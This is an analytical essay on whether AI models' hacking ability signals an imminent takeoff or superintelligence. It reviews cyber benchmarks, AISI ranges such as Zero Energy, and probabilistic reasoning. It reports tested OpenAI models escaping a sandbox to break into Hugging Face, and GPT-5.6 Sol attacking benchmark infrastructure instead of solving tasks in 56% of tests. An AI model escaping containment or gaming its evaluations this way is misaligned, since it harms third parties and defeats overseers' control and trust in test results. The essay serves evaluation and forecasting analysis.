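# Whether AI skill at hacking signals imminent superintelligence or takeoff

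## The claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a general-purpose AI model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In July, according to the University of Sydney (2026), two models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some commentators and AI executives took these events as a sign that AI will soon surpass human intelligence altogether, or that AI progress is about to move beyond human control. Several computer scientists think neither conclusion follows.

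The argument uses AI's skill at hacking to forecast the progress of AI as a whole. Software security is a specialised trade, and a machine could in principle become very good at it while remaining mediocre at nearly everything else. Getting from "AI can now break into computers" to "superintelligence is near" therefore requires several further claims, which people who make the argument briefly usually leave unstated.

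### The terms

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on such systems, uses nearly the same words, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Because the definition covers essentially all cognitive tasks, a program that hacks better than any human but can do little else is not superintelligent, just as a chess program that beats every grandmaster is not.

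A takeoff is a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply, usually through recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for this in 1965, and the psychologist Gary Marcus quotes it in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's loop starts with superintelligence, but people who worry about a takeoff today often think an AI that is merely good at AI research could start the loop and that superintelligence would result. On that version, a skill well short of superintelligence could be an early warning, which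 is why people look for one in AI's skill at hacking.

Executives tend to speak of "the singularity" instead, a word with several meanings. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defines it as the point beyond which nobody can predict or control where technology goes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, compares two other meanings. The futurist Ray Kurzweil meant a merger of humans and computers around 2045, while Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2025 of a gradual change that people would come to find routine. Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the term. The most testable reading of the executives' statements is that a takeoff has begun or is about to.

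In computer security, vulnerability discovery is finding a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Exploit development is turning a known flaw into a working way to make the software do something it shouldn't. A person can have one skill without the other. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that exploit development, including combining several steps into a complete attack, was what concerned Anthropic most about Mythos Preview.

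A zero-day is a software flaw that the maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, contrast it with an "N-day", a flaw that someone has disclosed but that many users have not yet fixed. The published fix for an N-day shows where to look. Nobody has published the details of a zero-day, so a model that finds one cannot simply be repeating a write-up from its training data.

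### Who has drawn the inference

The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman (2026) made this claim in *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, published the week of the announcement: "Superintelligent AI is arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area." He based it on having heard that even Anthropic did not expect a model to get so good at finding and exploiting flaws so soon. Most of the column is about what criminals and small states could do with such a tool, and it contains no argument about AI research or self-improvement.

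Friedman's phrase superintelligence "in this area" is a contradiction, since superintelligence ordinarily means superiority in all areas. His source also claimed less than superiority within this one. Anthropic said that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, which leaves the most skilled humans ahead. The remaining claim is that one important skill arrived earlier than informed people expected, which might be a reason to expect other skills early too.

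Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds competing models, went further. In July 2026 he wrote on X that "We are in the Singularity", in reply to a post that included the Hugging Face break-in among recent AI advances. According to Live Science, his evidence was that AI systems had hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematics problems. Altman told a podcast the same month that the singularity had come. The reporter, Quiroz-Gutierrez, connects this to hacking, but the quoted remarks do not.

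Musk's record makes it hard to treat his post as a response to the hacking evidence in particular. Fortune (2026) reported that he had already announced "the very early stages of the singularity" at the end of January, before Mythos Preview, in response to a social network on which AI agents post to one another. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that in November he declared that superintelligence had arrived, this time in response to a mathematical result. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, had announced a proof of the hypothesis that he developed with the company's Claude model, and that two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified it a day later. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving"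 after the same announcement, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* treats his post as an implicit reaction to it. Musk may still be right, but he reached the same conclusion from a chat forum, a break-in and a theorem, so his conclusion depends little on the break-in.

Philip Fox's more careful version of the claim, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, is the one worth testing. He says that Mythos "is not primarily about cybersecurity". He first argues that a model that finds zero-days no human ever documented, one of them 27 years old, is adding to knowledge rather than reciting it. Mythos is also a general-purpose model whose hacking skill comes with strong coding skill, and coding is a general ability because people can solve so many problems by writing a program. Coding is also an ingredient of recursive self-improvement, which AI companies openly plan to pursue. So the hacking results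 matter to Fox as a visible sign of abilities that bear on AI research. He does not say that a takeoff is near, and he notes that people disagree about how much recursive self-improvement would speed up AI progress.

### Who rejects it

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the Hugging Face break-in showed incompetence at sandboxing, the routine practice of running a program where it cannot reach anything outside. He dismissed the hacking itself as "script kiddie automation" (a script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who runs other people's tools). Poor sandboxing explains how the models got out, but not how much skill they needed to break in somewhere else. His second criticism does concern skill, but it applies only to particular break-ins, and not to the flaws that Mythos Preview found in code that, by Anthropic's account, had survived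 decades of expert review.

Marcus objects that no system meets Good's definition, which requires a machine to beat experts at everything. Marcus has a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten expert-level tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and he counted no more than two that AI could do. This is a strong reply to Musk, who says that the singularity is here, but a weaker one to anyone who says that it is close, since a system could fail eight tasks one year and pass them soon after. Marcus also thinks superintelligence will most likely not come this decade, but the count of tasks cannot establish that, and he made the count before the Riemann proof.

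Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, raised a different objection when Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed him. He says a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas the OpenAI models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. This is a fair point about control, but it has less bearing on speed, because an AI that only does what its developers ask could accelerate research a great deal if they ask for better AI.

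### The five links

Written out, the inference from hacking to takeoff has five steps:

1. The results are real. AI models do find and exploit serious flaws in software that people rely on, with little human help.
2. The results reflect general ability, as opposed to a talent or a course of training peculiar to hacking.
3. General ability is accelerating, and not just climbing at the rate it has kept for years.
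4. That ability extends to AI research: a model that can hack can also do the work by which people improve AI, or soon will.
5. AI research done by AI compounds, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

People dispute every one of these, in different ways. One dispute is over whether the results are real. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and found it a step up from earlier leading models. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its results. He accepts that Mythos is finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but disputes how far ahead it is. That affects the size of any leap more than whether the skill exists.

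Fox's argument needs the model's hacking skill to come from more general abilities, and Anthropic does attribute it to skill at coding and reasoning. But according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney think there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines both climb. In their view, AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, a model's skill at hacking is weak evidence of its ability at anything else.

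*Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, by Cal Newport, challenges Friedman on acceleration. Newport sees steady progress where Friedman saw a leap, because researchers were already using language models to exploit known flaws in 2024 and Anthropic had credited its previous model with more than 500 zero-days. Fox answers that if Mythos is merely on trend, the trend is steep. He may well be right. But if the steep trend was already visible before April, it supports a forecast by itself, and the hacking results confirm it without making a takeoff any likelier than it looked before.

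The evidence on AI research so far concerns code. Anthropic reports that AI writes 80% of the code it produces, a figure the Council on Foreign Relations repeats. Research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running and judging what the results mean, which this figure doesn't measure.

On compounding, Crowcroft concedes that AI improved mainly by AI is "slowly arriving" but denies that this is new. People have always used tools to make better tools, and compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, have long helped build better compilers. They sped up programming without setting off runaway improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks current systems lack continual learning, so each is like a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

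Hacking skill signals a takeoff only if every link in the chain holds. If the skill comes from specialised training, for instance, the hacking results have no bearing on the rest of the chain, even if the rest holds. A takeoff might still be coming, but the evidence for it would have to come from somewhere other than hacking.

A chain of five links is also less likely to hold than it seems. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives each link an 80% chance of holding if the links before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier links hold because the links are not independent. A model whose hacking reflects broad ability is more likely to be useful in AI research than one that is good only at hacking, so someone who judged each link in isolation and then multiplied would get too low a figure.

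### Hacking results as evidence

Even a sound chain does not fix how far a hacking result should move anyone's opinion. Probability theory supplies a rule for that, Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that a takeoff is near, and the evidence is a leap in hacking ability.

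Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeoff is near. They believe a leap in AI hacking skill would be 90% likely if a takeoff were near and 60% likely if it weren't, because AI was going to get good at hacking anyway. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives 1.5 to 9, so seeing the leap raises the probability of a near takeoff from 10% to about 14%. If the leap were only 10% likely without a near takeoff, the ratio would be 9, the odds would become 9 to 9, and the probability would rise to 50%.

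Both calculations give the leap a 90% chance of occurring if a takeoff is near. They differ only in how likely the leap is if no takeoff is near, and that probability determines whether the leap is weak or strong evidence of a takeoff. The dispute over hacking is therefore about that probability. Arguing that a takeoff would surely produce superb hackers does not resolve it.

The starting point matters as well. The table keeps the invented 90% and varies the prior.

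| Probability before the leap | After, if the leap was 60% likely without a takeoff | After, if it was 10% likely without a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 10% | 14% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |

Real opinions differ at least this much. CBS News cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. People with such different views could agree completely about what Mythos Preview did and how surprising it was, and still disagree about the future.

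Successive headlines about AI hacking can't be counted as independent evidence of a takeoff. Two independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise a 10% probability of takeoff to 20%. But once we know that models can hack well, another break-in by similar models is likely with or without a takeoff, so its ratio is close to 1 and it barely changes the probability. Similarly, if one improvement in training produced both the hacking and mathematical skills that Musk cites together, they are weaker evidence than two independent surprises would be.

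Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, what lies ahead looks impossibly steep and what lies behind looks flat. Because people would have this impression everywhere on the curve, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's view of whether a turning point has come.

A weak link in the chain lowers the ratio in the same way. Suppose developers can train a model specifically for hacking, partly because a computer can often check whether an attack worked. Then leaps in hacking will occur even in worlds where AI research stays slow, so seeing one is only weak evidence that research is speeding up. A leap that came without such training, along with equal gains in work that is less easily checked, would be much harder to explain without a broad acceleration.

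## What hacking tests measure, and what models have achieved on them

The first step in the argument is the claim that AI models find and exploit serious flaws with little human help. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests. These vary widely in how much of a real attack they reproduce, so a perfect score on an easy test can be weaker evidence than a score of 40% on a hard one.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

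In a capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, the model gets some tools and an instruction to break into a small system that has a weakness. It succeeds if it retrieves a "flag", usually a short string of text, stored inside the system. A computer can check the string, so testers can run many attempts without grading each one by hand.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 narrow tasks of this sort at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before April 2025 no model could complete any at the expert level. A year later, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert attempts. Later in April 2026 AISI published expert scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview leads on the earlier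 figure and GPT-5.5 on the later one, but the gap is too small to matter. Both scored well above the next models, GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%).

These puzzles leave out much of what a real attack involves. Someone put the weakness there, so the solver knows there is one to find. In a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem described CTFs as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. A real attack may also need dozens of steps across many machines, where one failure can end the attempt, while a CTF tests one skill at a time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also warns that CTFs may be approaching saturation, the point at which the best models all score too high for a test to distinguish them.

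### Benchmarks built from known flaws

Exploit benchmarks give a model unpatched versions of real programs, with flaws that other people have already disclosed. CyberGym provides a description of a flaw and requires only an input that triggers it, so it tests whether a model can reproduce the flaw more than whether it could use the flaw in an attack. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test the harder stage of developing an exploit.

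When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was worried about contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test's answers in its training data. This is a serious risk with published flaws, because security researchers often post detailed accounts of how to exploit them. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 high-severity flaws disclosed more recently, all of them in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 39.0% on the newer set and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to a blog post by the company noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*.

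Memorised answers or harder flaws in the newer set could explain the fall from 100% to 39%, and we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed. OpenAI's comparison between models is more informative. On the newer flaws, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used far fewer tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Memorisation is a weaker explanation for that gap, because OpenAI chose these flaws for being recent.

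A benchmark of known flaws does not test whether a model can find flaws, because somebody has already found them. While working on the newer set, however, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its attack.

A model can also earn an automatic score through shortcuts, as became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI agents running ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later used the benchmark's hardest tasks to test whether a model would attack the infrastructure around the test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. If a model takes such shortcuts, testers have to check how it got its score before treating the score as a measure of skill at writing exploits.

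### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can stage a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", represents a company with around 20 machines on four subnetworks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts without login credentials and must reach a protected database and take the data. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, which show testers how far an unsuccessful run got, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

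In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete runs raised that average, and the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, and reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it finished 6 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to show much by themselves, because two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would still differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, gives better evidence of improvement. The first version never completed it, although AISI noted that the model got stuck in the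 ordinary office systems, not the industrial ones. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, but in May it reported 3 of 10. In the May post, AISI attributed the new Mythos result to the newer checkpoint but gave no reason for the change in GPT-5.5's. It may have run the model again or rescored an attempt. Either way, a one-run difference has no bearing on how capable the model is. A model with a true success rate of 25% would finish exactly two of ten runs about 28% of the time and exactly three about 25% of the time.

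By August an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had also finished the range. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The two best closed models finished the range in six and seven of ten runs. According to TechInformed, the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. An average of 17 of the 32 steps is therefore less than 17/32 of the work of a complete attack.

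The Last Ones is an easy target in several respects. Its designers left a route to the database, nobody defends the network, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

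### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a range called "Zero Energy" to test that. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network has three separate parts for the company's office, management and research systems. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators must do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, and the network runs automated protection software.

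Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones mainly in that its designers planted no route to the goal, so nobody could guarantee that it had a solution. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports secondhand that the NCSC's review had found no complete path. AISI told the models to obtain a credential for the research network's administrator account and gave them no hints.

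On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* that both models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 may still fail occasionally, since one with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in 20.

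The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI was most interested in how the models worked. Its technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, describes them forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test these, and building or repairing their own tools. They combined what they learned on different systems and drew on several branches of computer science. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges, and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. A planted route gives a model less reason to experiment, so the new behaviour may be partly due to the range. But GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on the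 same kind of open problem, so the range can't explain all of the change.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that hacking ability advanced faster in 2026 than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts through the year.

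However, a configuration error made the test easier than AISI had intended by giving the models more initial access to internal systems, though no login credentials. The models therefore started as if they had already broken into the network, which security specialists call assumed compromise. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI's prediction was presumably about the harder range it thought it had built, so the prediction missed by somewhat less than it seems.

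These faults matter less for comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start, since the error was in the range itself, and it still failed. If so, an easier starting position can't explain the difference between its result and GPT-6 Astra's.

The test also differed from real-world conditions. AISI disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so members of the public could not simply repeat the attack with the released versions. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI defenders were watching or responding. In a median run of 15 or 42 hours, a competent security team would have had plenty of time to notice the attack. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

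Some of the artificial features made the task harder than a real one. Zero Energy had none of the old, unmaintained systems that real companies have. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI also regards the results as a lower bound, since a larger budget, better software around the model or human guidance could improve them.

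In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside the results, Haigh wrote that the test is not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. The two claims are compatible because many organisations are not hardened and have no capable security team.

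### Flaws that nobody planted, in software that people use

A simulated network, however realistic, contains only what its builders put into it. The FrontierCyber benchmark from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, instead uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets an objective that testers can verify, such as taking control of a program, but there is no guarantee that it can be achieved. Some tasks require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic setting.

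In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol 34. Irregular also ran the two models on longer multi-stage scenarios and on a set of narrow exercises:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
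| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Narrow exercises: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Narrow exercises: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Narrow exercises: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and the models' scores don't follow them closely. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A challenge's difficulty for a model evidently depends only partly on what makes it look hard to a human expert. Astra solved no Elite challenges, which shows that there are targets it cannot yet break, but the labels are a poor guide to which targets models will break next.

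Scores for evasion, the skill of getting past defences unnoticed, barely changed between Astra and its predecessor, although the two models otherwise differ widely. Zero Energy hardly tested evasion because it had no human defenders. These results suggest that Astra is much better than its predecessor at getting into systems but about as likely to get caught. An organisation that monitors its network has more protection against these models than the perfect record on Zero Energy implies.

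While attempting the challenges, Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed. One affected a widely used open-source database system, including its latest release at the time, and let an attacker run commands on the server. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. A third let an app on an up-to-date mobile device change or delete text messages that it only had permission to read. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the affected companies and projects and has withheld the technical details, which is normal practice but means outsiders cannot yet check the findings.

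OpenAI reported stronger results from its own assessments, which human experts led. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser with its sandbox on and combined them into a complete attack that reached the underlying computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

Based on this evidence, OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating for cybersecurity, the first it has given to any model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can find and exploit new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction, given suitable tools and access. A model qualifies for the rating if it can either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of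 attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

Irregular's conclusion seems to conflict with that rating. It found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and they tested different systems. But OpenAI's first criterion requires many systems, and its published account describes only one browser and one operating system. The Zero Energy result, three months later, supports the rating better on the second criterion, because the models worked out a whole attack on a protected network when given only an objective. However, the configuration error and the disabled protections weaken that evidence.

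The consultancy Booz Allen tested nine leading models on two kinds of flaw. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, all nine scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted, but zero on a real, unseen flaw in a large software library. This is a good reason to distrust scores on planted flaws. It is weaker evidence that models cannot find real ones, since it concerns a single flaw, and even Astra fails 61% of Irregular's Hard challenges.

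The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a model found a weakness that let an ordinary user of a real computing system access other people's work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model used less than £150 in tokens to find it.

### How well the first link holds

The tests support the first link, even if any one of them is set aside. Capture-the-flag scores and the original ExploitBench would be weak evidence by themselves, because models can do well on them by finding planted weaknesses or recalling memorised answers. Neither explanation accounts for finding zero-days in current software, such as those that Irregular and OpenAI report, or for success on a network whose designers had left no route. People still chose the targets, supplied the tools and set the goal, but in AISI's runs they did not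 guide the attack, so those runs count as "little human help".

AISI is a government body and publishes its failures along with its results, but its ranges are simulations. The strongest findings about real products are less independent, since they come from OpenAI, which sells the model, and from Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Anthropic's claims about the flaws found through Project Glasswing have the same problem. Outsiders will be able to check many of these findings once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and the details are public. For now, it is much clearer that models can hack than exactly how well they can do it.

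The biggest gap in the tests is the lack of alert human defenders. This gap matters less for forecasting AI progress than for a company deciding how worried to be. A forecast depends on whether models have acquired a difficult technical skill, and they could have it even if most of their attacks on well-run organisations would fail.

The size of the latest gain is harder to determine because it varies by test. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, the share of challenges solved rose from 15% to 38% between the same two models.

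## Why hacking results can jump when general ability has not

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra looks much larger on Zero Energy than on FrontierCyber, so the size of a jump depends heavily on what the testers count.

A leap in hacking results is strong evidence of a takeoff only if it would be unlikely without a broad acceleration of AI, and there are several reasons to expect leaps anyway. An attack takes many steps, so small gains in reliability at each step can multiply into a large gain in overall success. A hacker can fail hundreds of times and needs only one success. A company that pays for more searching will find more flaws, and better software around a model can improve its results without any change to the model. Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for judging how much of a leap these effects explain, because so many outsiders have tried to check or reproduce Anthropic's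 claims about it.

### Long chains

Suppose an attack takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is p^n. The table shows this probability for a short attack and for one with 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones.

| Success rate per step | Completes 8 steps | Completes 32 steps | Average steps completed out of 32 |
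|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 85% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 27.2 |

When the success rate per step rises from 90% to 98%, complete 32-step attacks become 15 times as common, but the average number of steps completed less than triples. This looks like a breakthrough to someone who counts only complete attacks, but to someone who looks at individual steps, it looks like a good model getting somewhat better. Both descriptions are accurate, though the second can understate the change, since a model that fails 2% of the time makes a fifth as many mistakes as one that fails 10% of the time.

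Machine-learning researchers have had a similar dispute about language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) described tasks that small models could not do and larger ones could, often with a sudden rise in between, and called these abilities "emergent". *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) argued in reply that the suddenness often came from the scoring. If an answer to a sum counts only when every digit is right, the score is roughly the accuracy per digit raised to the power of the number of digits. The score therefore stays near zero until the accuracy per digit is high, then rises steeply. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps they examined became gradual improvements.

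Anthropic has a hacking test that gives partial credit. It ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). According to figures relayed by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos #2*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none above it. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. It therefore caused a little over twice as many crashes as each earlier model, and it also took complete control of some programs, which neither earlier model did in this test.

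The jump at level 5 reflects a real threshold for anyone who has to defend software. An attacker who controls a program has broken in, while one who only crashes it has caused a nuisance, and that difference would exist however Anthropic scored the test. The lower levels are probably the better guide for forecasting AI progress in general, because they also register improvement that falls short of the threshold.

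The p^n model is a simplification, because real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, as Opus 4.6 did, would finish about 22% of its runs, and one that averaged 22, as Mythos Preview did, would finish about 46%. Opus 4.6 never finished and Mythos Preview finished three of ten runs, as one would expect if the later steps are harder. In the extreme case, where one step is hard and the other 31 are trivial, the chance of finishing is the chance of passing the hard step, with no compounding across steps.

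Agents can also retry. A model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of completing 32 steps without an error. If it notices its failures and can try each step up to three times, its success rate per step rises to 97.3% and its chance of finishing to 42%, assuming that tries are independent and failures do no lasting damage. Learning to notice and recover from mistakes could therefore make a model dangerous without making it any better at the individual steps.

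Multiplying success rates across a chain of steps exaggerates the improvement between models, but it cannot fully account for the largest jump Anthropic reported. The company had models write working exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview 181 times. Mowshowitz gives the success rates as less than 1% and 72.4%. If writing such an exploit took five independent steps, Mythos Preview's error rate at each step would have to be less than about a ninth of Opus 4.6's to produce that difference. For 32 steps, it would have to be less than about a thirteenth.

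The Firefox test was narrower than its figure of 181 exploits suggests. Newport cites the security researcher Philo Groves, who noted that the attack required some common protections to be switched off and built on flaws that Opus had found. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, so few of the exploits were separate discoveries. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

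### Many tries

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% chance per attempt and 500 attempts, this comes to about 99%. About 495 of those attempts would fail, but that matters little to a bug hunter who can run all 500.

Most jobs tolerate fewer mistakes than hacking does. An accountant or a pilot has to get nearly everything right, and someone who is 99% reliable on each of 500 decisions has only a 0.7% chance of making no mistakes. A model could therefore become very useful to hackers while still being far too unreliable to replace people in most jobs.

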